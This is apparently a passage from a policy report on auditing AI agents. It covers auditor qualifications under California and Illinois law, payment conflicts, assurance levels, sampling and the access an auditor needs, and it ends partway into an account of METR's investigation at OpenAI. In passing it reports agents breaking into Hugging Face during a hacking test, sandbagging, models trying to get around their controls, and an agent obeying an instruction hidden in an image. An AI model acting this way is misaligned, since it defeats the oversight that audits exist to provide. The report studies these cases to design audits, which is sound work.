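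Licensed accountants must register too, but the law then treats them as meeting its rules on independence and on the contents of reports. In return, they must follow their profession's standards, and their reports must address the subjects that the law requires. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The exemption makes some sense, because accountants already have an ethics code and a licence they can lose. But it also covers the law's requirement of technical skill and any professional standards that the agency adopts later. The accountants' code requires competence only in general terms and has no specific requirements on prompt injection or an agent's permissions.

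Legislators also tightened the rules on moving between auditor and auditee. As introduced in February 2025, the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. A committee then proposed to "further restrict the revolving door" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025). By July, the bill also barred auditors from examining any organisation that had employed them in the previous 12 months (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

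The final law weakens both rules. An individual may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as their part ends. The 12-month rule on past employment now applies only to people whose old job gave them material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who built a bank's payment agent must wait a year after leaving the bank before auditing the agent, but a former marketing employee need not wait.

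Changing the rule on past employment seems reasonable when few people have the right skills. Dropping the rule on later employment is more worrying, because an auditor who hopes to work for a client can audit it leniently without mentioning a job. That rule did have a drawback, since the draft had to make an exception to California's law against non-compete agreements.

### Illinois lets the developer decide

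The Illinois General Assembly's act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

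The bill's critics said it would let almost anyone carry out audits. On 13 May 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, told a committee that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, CNHI reported. Amendments the following week clarified who could carry out audits. TechNet, an industry association, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications.

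Curran's neighbour would probably fail the test in the final act unless he had employed safety experts. The test requires experience of employing or hiring experts but does not clearly require any of them to work on the audit. The developer also decides whether a candidate qualifies, and the state sees the report only afterwards.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the act supports this point. They also claim that the act forbids the use of evaluation laboratories with research ties to developers, but its wording does not go that far. A financial interest clearly includes shares and might include a large research contract, but it is hard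 to see how it would include unpaid collaboration. The act also lacks California's rule against auditors reviewing their own work, so a consultant who designed a developer's safety controls might later audit them.

The dates are also poorly aligned. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria for verification organisations are due and a year before California's registry has to exist. They will probably choose their first auditors without help from either list. Those choices could last, because an auditor that has completed one audit will find it much easier to demonstrate competence for the next.

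| Scheme | Who decides that an auditor is fit | Test of competence before the first audit | Who can withdraw recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO accreditation | Accreditation body | Review of procedures and staff, and observation of audits | Accreditation body |
| EU notified bodies | National notifying authority | Review of staff, independence and insurance | Notifying authority |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The agency, under procedures due on the same date |
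| California AB 1405 | Nobody, since auditors register themselves | None | The agency, with a separate complaints route for accountants |
| Illinois | The developer | Whatever the developer accepts as "demonstrated competence" | Nobody, as there is no list |

### The conflict when the auditee pays

Every scheme in the table allows the auditee to pay its auditor. SB 813 and the Illinois act forbid fees that depend on the result, while AB 1405 says only that reasonable pay is not in itself a prohibited interest. Banning result-dependent fees removes only the most obvious form of the conflict. An auditor that earns $150,000 a year from a client still knows that a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality.

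The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's environmental regulator over two years. They took 473 industrial plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules:

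- Each plant received an auditor at random and could not choose its own.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements suggested that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules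 at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors, because auditors would have needed to please the plants to get work.

The result should apply best to the parts of an agent audit that resemble measurement. A second team could trace fifty of the same payments through the logs, or press the stop button again and time how long the agent takes to stop. If its results differed sharply from the auditor's, the regulator would know something was wrong. A back-check is much less useful for a judgement, such as whether supervisors have enough time to review each case, because two honest auditors might disagree.

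Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had them, but if only two firms can audit a hospital's agents, choosing between them by lot changes little. Back-checking an agent is also harder than back-checking a factory's chimney, because the deployer may change the agent's model or permissions within days of the audit. The auditor would have to save a copy of the configuration so that the second team could test the same system.

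### Other ways to protect independence

Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and the EU generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. An auditor who knows the relationship is about to end has less to lose by being frank. This benefit is weaker if only three firms can do the work, because each can expect the client back before long. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a complicated deployment works, and may miss things in the first year.

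When audit fees are pooled, companies no longer pay their auditors directly. In a framework published in June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Anthropic's support carries some weight because it would be subject to such a scheme, but a pool funded by five developers would still leave auditors dependent on those five as a group. A pool funded by thousands of deployers would dilute each company's influence much more. It would need a fair way to set charges, perhaps based on the hours each audit takes, and somebody other than the auditee to choose the auditor.

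Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest arising from individuals' careers, but not from the firm's income. They also make auditors harder to recruit in a field this small, because some good engineers will avoid auditing altogether if a year of auditing a laboratory means it can't hire them for a year. A regulator could limit this effect by applying the rule only to people who led the audit or signed the report.

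A public overseer could enforce all of these rules. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. The board sets auditing standards and inspects a sample of each firm's work, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for smaller ones. It can also fine or bar firms and individuals. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies rather than from the firms it inspects.

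The draft Great American AI Act would have created something similar for developers' auditors. A federal centre would have licensed them, set rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, received their results and suspended those that broke the rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's registry lacks the most important of these powers, routine inspection. Clients rarely complain about lenient auditors, so a system driven by complaints will tend to miss the auditors that a regulator should worry about.

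For agents, the strongest combination would be for the regulator to assign auditors from a list of tested ones, with fees set on a fixed scale and back-checks on a sample of audits. As long as auditors are scarce, a regulator could let deployers choose from the list and rely on back-checks to keep the auditors honest. Back-checks need only a small team, and they work even if the auditee pays the auditor.

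### The argument that a registry is premature

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 because it thought the AI auditing profession was not ready. In a joint letter with three technology associations, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex work. At a July 2025 hearing, its representative called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

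A company must display its state registration number in advertisements for covered audits. Many customers will take the number as a sign of quality, despite the notice on the agency's website. A registry that admits everyone could therefore contribute to the audit-washing that critics fear.

Supporters replied that waiting would not produce a profession of AI auditors. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, expected people to move into the work once there was a market for it, and thought a registry would help companies that had never bought an audit find an auditor. TechEquity Action argued that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out in 2025 that several AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had required audits of hiring tools.

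New York's experience supports both sides. The requirement created a market for audits within a few years, but the audits were few and suspiciously favourable, as the previous section described.

Legislators partly accommodated the Chamber by delaying the registry from 2027 to 2029 and requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. Through SB 813, they also gave the state a way to identify better-qualified auditors. But the Chamber had also opposed an earlier version of that bill unless it was amended. It said that a seven-person commission could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry, and that established standards organisations were better suited to the task. The final law has no commission and relies on working groups. The Chamber's doubts about the commission's expertise were reasonable, but it is hard to argue both that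 a registry must wait for standards and that the state should not help to set them.

The more convincing criticism of AB 1405 is that it is too weak. A registry is useful even at an early stage because it shows who is auditing and by what methods, and gives people a place to report misconduct. But without a test of competence, or at least regular inspection, deployers would learn little about which auditor to hire.

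### How many auditors exist and what audits cost

There appears to be no reliable count of people qualified to audit AI agents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three AI auditing firms (Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl) and noted that bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors certify individuals. The firms that grew up around New York's law have mainly checked hiring tools for bias. Much of that work compares selection rates between groups, which is different from checking whether an agent's credentials would let it delete a client's backups.

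The skills exist, but mostly in different kinds of organisation. Accounting firms know how to examine an organisation against written criteria, as Malackowski and Malackowski observe, but have yet to build expertise in frontier models into their methods. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually issue opinions on compliance. Security companies, which Malackowski and Malackowski do not discuss, know how to break into systems and trace what happened afterwards. The first agent audits will probably need teams drawn from all three.

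There is even less evidence on cost. The Business Software Alliance told California's legislators that audits were costly, and a lobbyist for AI start-ups called them an "expensive requirement" in Illinois, CNHI reported. The published accounts give no figures for either claim, and the Illinois requirement applies only to large developers. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verification would cost suppliers €3,000 to €7,500 for each high-risk system. The Commission based this on an average system worth about €170,000, and the estimate predates modern agents. An audit that examines a year of logs and tests live controls would surely cost more.

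An audit would cost roughly $120,000 if three auditors spent four weeks on one deployment, or 480 hours in total, and charged $250 an hour. For the payments firm, this would be 0.3% of the $40 million that its agents refund each year. For the twelve-person IT contractor in the previous section, it might be more than one employee's annual salary.

If 3,000 deployments needed such audits every year, the work would take 1.44 million hours a year, or about 900 full-time auditors working 1,600 hours each. A large accounting firm could find that many staff, but probably not that many who understand agents. This likely shortage supports the phased start suggested in the previous section.

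### Minimum qualifications for auditing agents

The following checklist is a proposal. It borrows from the laws and standards above, and none of them contains all of it.

1. **Proven skill.** Before its first audit, the team finds faults that the regulator has planted in a test agent, such as missing log entries, an excessive permission or a stop button that leaves queued actions running.
2. **A mixed team.** At least one member has built or attacked agents that use tools, one is trained in audit evidence and sampling, and one knows the field in which the agent works, such as payments or medicine.
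3. **No financial ties.** The audit firm has no shares in, loans from or other business with the deployer, the developer of the underlying model or the main software supplier.
4. **Limited dependence.** No client provides more than 15% of the firm's income, a threshold at which the international ethics code for accountants already calls for safeguards. New firms may need a few years to reach it.
5. **No review of its own work.** The firm has not designed, built or operated any control that it will test.
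6. **Cooling-off in both directions.** Nobody on the team has worked on the agent for the auditee in the past 12 months, and those who lead or sign the audit may not join the auditee for 12 months afterwards.
7. **A fixed fee.** The parties agree the fee before the work begins, and no part of it depends on the result.
8. **Repeatable methods.** The firm writes down its procedure and keeps its evidence for ten years, as AB 1405 requires, so that another auditor can repeat the tests. If it uses AI to read the logs, it does not rely solely on the model that runs the agent.
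9. **Secure handling.** The firm can protect the credentials, logs and personal data it receives. Under SB 813, California must consider lapses in cybersecurity when it sets rules for suspending a verification organisation.
10. **Somebody to hold responsible.** A named person signs the conclusion, the firm carries liability insurance and accepts back-checks, and its staff can report misconduct to the authorities without losing their jobs.

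## Setting the criteria, the period and the level of assurance

Before testing starts, somebody has to decide what the auditor will judge the agent against, what period the conclusion will cover and how much the auditor will check directly. These choices can determine the result. The payments firm with 200 refund agents might pass an audit against its own policy covering one day in December and fail one against a regulator's rules covering the whole year, even though the agents behaved the same way in both cases.

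### Where the criteria come from

An auditor can judge an agent against the company's own policy, a statute or a standard written by an outside body. The company's policy usually fits the agent best, because the company knows which tools the agent has, but it also has a reason to promise little. The company can't rewrite a statute, but statutes are general and slow to change. An outside standard makes it possible to compare companies. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no criteria that were both widely accepted and detailed enough to audit against.

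The accountancy body ICAEW lists relevance and completeness among the characteristics that the international framework for assurance work uses to judge whether criteria are suitable. Relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help readers decide, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion. ICAEW adds that criteria suited to a regulator may not suit other readers. For example, a financial regulator may want to know whether the refund agents overpay, while a consumer group may want to know whether they wrongly turn people down.

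The Journal of Accountancy describes an American standard under which criteria normally count as suitable if experts developed them through due process, such as a public consultation. Otherwise, the accountant must check that the criteria are objective, measurable, complete and relevant, and should decline the work if the criteria fail that check.

### How a developer can pass with a weak framework

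In Illinois, the auditee writes many of the criteria itself. Under Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's act, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of its models. The act mostly lets the developer decide how strict to be.

Suppose two developers test their models on 20 simulated cyberattacks. One promises not to release a model that completes more than two, and the other sets its limit at 18. If each releases a model that completes ten, the auditor must report a deviation at the first developer and may find nothing wrong at the second.

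The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason and defends it on the ground that safety benchmarks are still disputed. It also warns that auditors cannot meaningfully check vague commitments, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and urges other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves. The act's penalties may encourage vagueness, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and precise commitments are easier to break.

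The auditor has some room to criticise a weak framework. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that these controls could include board oversight, procedures for escalating incidents and rules for changing the framework. An accountant who applied the suitability test might also refuse to audit promises that nobody can measure, but the developer could then look for a less demanding auditor.

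A developer can also rewrite its framework during the year, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If the stricter developer raised its limit from two attacks to 18 in July, a careful auditor would judge the releases before July against the old limit and point out the change, although the act requires neither.

### Whether the Illinois audit covers incident reporting

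Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the act's "framework requirements". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says it covers compliance with "the Act's obligations", and Latham & Watkins refer to "the Act's requirements". Davis Wright Tremaine mention only developer "compliance". The difference matters because the deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are in Section 15, while the framework and the audit are in Section 10.

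The act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which means all of Section 10. Besides the framework, Section 10 requires transparency reports on new models and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The drafters wrote "this Act" elsewhere when they meant the whole law, so on a literal reading the auditor has no duty to check the Section 15 deadlines, which are 72 hours for a report to the state and 24 hours for a warning about imminent danger to life.

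Two other provisions support a wider scope. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. Section 17 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if the audits under that law cover "critical safety incident reporting". That condition would be odd if the Illinois audit did not cover reporting at all.

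Suppose a developer reports an incident after five days. If it promised in its framework to report within 72 hours, the auditor should record a deviation on either reading. If it promised only to report "promptly", the auditor may have nothing to record on the literal reading, although the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the missed deadline. The literal reading seems stronger, but a court could disagree. A developer can avoid the problem by naming Section 15 as an extra criterion in its contract with the auditor.

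### One day or a whole year

Companies that handle other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on their controls over matters such as security and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a specific date, as KLR's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. That period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*.

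At the payments firm, a Type 1 auditor might confirm on 1 December that the agents cannot pay more than $500 without approval. A Type 2 auditor would take random samples from the whole year, and might discover that an engineer removed the limit for ten days in March to clear a backlog. But an auditor who checked 25 random days would have only about a 51% chance of including at least one of those ten, and checking 60 days would raise the chance to about 84%. For a control like this one, searching the bank's records for every refund above $500 would work better.

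In a Type 2 report, managers also have to assert in writing that their description fairly presents the system as it existed throughout the period, according to a comparison published by the Department of Labor (2022). For an agent, that description should list every model version, tool and permission in use during the year, with dates. The auditor could then check the description against the firm's technical records.

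The Illinois act requires an annual audit but doesn't say what period it must cover. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied", which suggests that the audit covers a past period. The duty to follow a framework and the duty to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no period of required compliance to examine. The auditor could check the design of the controls early in 2028 and test how they worked later in the year. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

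### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and relies less on trust. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of feasibility.

| Level | Scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over a few weeks or months | Queries to several versions of the model, selected documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
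| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months | Some view inside the systems, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, any relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
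| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections without warning | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break established cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. According to the paper, this work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

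AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting of good results, but auditors could still miss a determined fraud.

At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. The paper suggests AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

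The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its estimated date for AAL-2 has passed, but that estimate depended on investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. The dates for the two highest levels look optimistic, since the paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible when it was written.

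Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The lowest figure is 2.5 times the $120,000 estimated in the previous section for auditing one deployment. An agent deployment should be cheaper to audit than a frontier developer, because the auditor does not have to investigate how the developer trained the model or test it for abilities such as weapons design.

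AAL-2's approach seems the right target for high-tier deployments (those that meet the test proposed earlier). At AAL-1, the refund firm might give the auditor a test account and a copy of its policy. The auditor would have to trust that the live agents had the same permissions as the test account, which is one of the things an audit most needs to check. With access to the firm's payment records and permission settings, the auditor could check this directly, without any advance in AI research. AAL-4 would be excessive for refunds.

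### How accurate findings can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it were the whole.

One form is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume the others are similar. Developers keep many versions of their models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The payments firm might likewise offer its refund agents for audit while a little-known agent in its finance department can pay any supplier any amount. To prevent this, the report should list every agent that holds credentials and mark the ones the auditor did not examine.

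Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Engineers may connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model at busy times. The tested system may also differ from the live one if the auditor tests a trial copy of the agent without confirming that the two match. To detect these differences, the auditor could take a digital fingerprint of the settings during the test and compare it with the live system's on several later dates.

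Agents that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. Suppose one agent lets customers change their bank details after confirming their email address, and another pays refunds to whatever account is on file. Each follows its rules, but together they allow a thief who has broken into a customer's email to collect that customer's refunds. An auditor who tested the agents separately would probably miss this.

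In the paper's remaining example, on security, a company protects its public product well but leaves its internal systems exposed. Customers might be unable to trick the refund agent, for instance, while every employee can open the folder that holds the agent's banking password.

### How long a conclusion stays valid

How quickly an audit goes out of date depends on how often the deployment changes and how many of the changes matter. Suppose the refund firm's supplier updates the model four times a year, and the firm changes the agents' instructions or tools every month and their permissions every week, for a total of 68 changes a year. If each change has a 5% chance of undermining the auditor's conclusion, the chance that the conclusion still holds after a year is only 3%. At 1% per change, it is about 50%. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion would be much more likely to hold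 at a firm that rarely changes its agents.

Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews and continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits, with the timing of checks depending on how quickly things change. An auditor would examine governance, safety culture and general security once or twice a year because these change slowly. A new release, further training of a model or an incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor settings and the system's behaviour.

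Illinois requires an audit only once a year. A developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a new transparency report when it deploys the new version, but it doesn't need a new audit. If the auditor finishes in February and the developer releases a very different model in March, the next audit may be most of a year away.

Reviews after major changes would close much of this gap, and they could be kept short by following the practice for SOC reports. Wolf & Company note that an organisation may use a Type 1 report to "reset" after a merger or other event that materially changes its controls. The refund firm's auditor could spend a few days checking the design of the new arrangement and leave the full test of how it worked to the next annual audit.

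But companies might split one large change into several small ones to avoid a review. If a review were required only when the refund limit rose by more than $100, the firm could raise it from $500 to $900 in four steps without one. The rule should therefore measure increases from the limit the auditor tested. Companies might also delay urgent security fixes to avoid paying for a review, so the rule should let them install a fix immediately and have it reviewed within, say, 30 days.

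Continuous monitoring finds changes fastest, but it works only for things that software can measure. A program can detect a new permission within minutes, but it can't easily determine whether supervisors have stopped reading the cases they approve. Monitoring can also compromise the auditor's independence. If the firm relies on the auditor's alarms to catch bad refunds, the auditor is running one of the controls it must judge. The firm should run the monitor itself and send the auditor a copy of every alert.

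Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and automatically lapses when one of them changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on which changes are large enough to affect an AI system's certification.

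For the refund agents, a reasonable list would include:

- a different model, or a new version of the same one, even if the supplier made the switch without asking
- a new tool or data source that lets the agents do something they could not do before
- wider permissions, such as a higher refund limit or the ability to change bank details
- weaker human approval, including a large rise in the number of cases each supervisor handles
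- a change to the software that records the agents' actions or stops them
- an incident in which a control that passed the audit failed

A change on this list does not necessarily void the whole report. If the firm switches to a new model, the auditor's finding about refund accuracy no longer holds. The finding about the $500 limit may still hold if the payment system enforces that limit regardless of what the model does. Auditors should therefore give a separate conclusion on each control, so that a change voids only the conclusions that depend on what changed.

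### Five criteria for the refund agents

A phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" is hard to audit because two competent auditors could disagree about what it requires. The following criteria would cover a full year and use numbers that a second auditor could check. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Payment limit.** The agents never refund more than $500 on one order without a recorded approval from an employee. All refunds on that order within 30 days count together, so that the agents cannot split a large refund into small ones.
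2. **Correct decisions.** At least 99% of the agents' decisions to pay a refund, and at least 99% of their decisions to refuse one, follow the firm's published refund rules.
3. **Records.** For at least 9,999 of every 10,000 refunds in the bank's records, the log shows the customer's request, the model version, the permissions in force and any approval.
4. **Stopping.** Within 60 seconds of an authorised employee pressing the stop button, the agents start no new refunds and no queued refund reaches the bank. Every test during the year meets this limit.
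5. **Incidents.** When a single fault has caused more than $5,000 in wrong refunds, a named manager learns of it within four hours. The clock starts with the payment that takes the total past $5,000, so the firm can't gain time by noticing late.

Nobody can review almost a million refunds by hand, so the auditor would use a sample to test the criterion on correct decisions. If they check 300 random payments and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the payments are wrong. If they find one error, they need a sample of about 475 to reach the same conclusion. They would need a separate sample of refusals. Across 980,000 unapproved payments, a 1% error rate would allow 9,800 wrong refunds, worth about $390,000 at the average of $40. The regulator should therefore set the minimum standard, and the firm could choose a stricter one.

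The auditor should write down the sampling method and the pass marks before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, known in science as pre-registration, because it stops people from adjusting the test to fit the results. They would still let auditors widen their inquiry if they find something unexpected. If the refund auditor came across the finance agent that can pay any supplier, the auditor could add it to the audit, but could not relax the 99% standard because the refund agents had scored 98%.

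## The auditor's access to systems, records and staff

To judge the refund agents against the five criteria above, an auditor needs evidence that only the payments firm and its suppliers hold. If the firm chooses what to show, it can pass the audit without lying by handing over only its most favourable records. The contract should therefore set the terms of access before the work begins.

### What to ask for

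Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of access and information that an auditor of a frontier developer might use. Most agent deployments would need far fewer. These eight would cover the refund agents:

| What the auditor needs | Question it answers | What a refund auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Production configuration | Which model, instructions, tools and filters do customers really deal with? | The live agents run on a newer model than the firm's documents describe |
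| Permission lists | What could the agents do, even if they have never done it? | Their bank credentials also allow payments to suppliers |
| Tool-call logs | What did the agents do, and in what order? | An agent paid a refund before checking the order |
| Test environment that matches production | What would the agents do in situations too risky to create for real? | They obey an instruction hidden in a photograph of a receipt |
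| Model internals, where relevant | Why did the model act as it did, and did it recognise the test? | Its written reasoning mentions that the customer looks fake |
| Change records | What was different earlier in the year, and who approved it? | Nobody approved a new tool that an engineer added in May |
| Governance minutes | What did managers know, and what did they decide? | Managers heard about wrong refunds and postponed the repair |
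| Private staff interviews | Do people work the way the documents describe? | Supervisors approve cases unread at the end of a shift |

The auditor needs the permission list as well as the logs, because logs record only what an agent did or tried to do. Suppose the agents' credentials allow 11 kinds of action and the logs show that the agents used four during the year. The firm got no benefit from the other seven, but an attacker who took control of an agent could use any of them.

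The auditor should carry out most attacks in a test environment connected to a simulated bank. A few live tests are still useful. For example, the auditor could place an order, ask for a $5 refund and check that the log, the bank's records and the customer's statement agree.

Interviews work only if staff can speak freely. The auditor should pick people from the full staff list, include some who work nights, and see them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Brundage and colleagues also count casual conversations with employees as a form of access. Legal protection for staff who speak candidly is patchy. Illinois bars retaliation against "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks or violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act defines these as employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so a refund supervisor at a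 payments firm would have no protection.

Customer complaints are also worth requesting, because a wrongly refused refund leaves no trace in the bank's records. A walkthrough, in which the auditor watches staff and agents handle one request from start to finish, is worth requesting as well.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send requests to a system and see only its responses. Grey-box access also shows some of the system's internals, such as the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), the scores it gave to possible next words, or samples of internal logs. An auditor with white-box access can examine everything about the model, including its architecture, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

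Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists. If the auditor writes "my manager has already approved this" and the agent pays $900, the auditor has found a fault without seeing inside the model. Proving that a fault doesn't exist is much harder. Suppose one in every 100,000 possible test requests contains wording that makes the agent pay any claim. An auditor who sends 300 random requests has a 0.3% chance of finding the fault, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

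Grey-box access helps to explain a result. When an agent refuses a fraudulent claim, its chain of thought may show whether it spotted the fraud or refused only because it misread a date. A chain of thought is useful evidence, but it can leave out part of what led to an answer. Auditors also worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test to avoid triggering safety limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use model internals to look for it.

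An auditor with white-box access can also change the model, for instance by training it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Brundage and colleagues also recommend testing versions without safety guardrails, to learn what would happen if the guardrails failed. But nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by studying its weights.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. They called for white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

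For agents, material outside the model, such as permissions, logs and change records, often matters more than the weights. An auditor could not learn from a complete copy of the model that an engineer at the payments firm lifted the refund limit for ten days in March. An auditor could test all five refund criteria without the weights, using only queries to the model, the firm's permissions, logs and change records, and the stop button. Model internals become important when the auditor must judge whether the model might try to get around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

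### What Illinois gives the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's act entitles a developer's auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and keep them confidential. It may also restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents.

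The access clause covers "materials" but does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a live system. A developer could argue that "materials" means documents and perhaps data, and provide nothing more. The auditor could reasonably reply that the act requires an assessment of internal controls, and that documents alone are rarely enough for one. Auditors also routinely question staff under the generally accepted standards that the act requires them to follow.

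But the act names nobody to settle disputes about what is reasonably necessary. An auditor who hopes to keep the client might not insist on access. Other states could avoid this problem with a clause that also covers interviews and live tests and provides a quick way to resolve disputes.

If limits on copying keep all the evidence in the developer's building, a second auditor may be unable to repeat the work. To address this, the developer could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor relied on, while the auditor takes away a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the file without disclosing its contents.

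The act does not require this arrangement, but it exempts the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. Developers therefore have less reason to fear that an auditor's notes will become public that way.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking skills. To investigate, METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from the research organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises, where they worked for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of outsiders working inside an AI company. It shows how much a conclusion can depend on access, although it was not an audit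 against written criteria.

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and part of an archive of messages the agents had sent one another. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The full message archive arrived late on the last day. The investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had.

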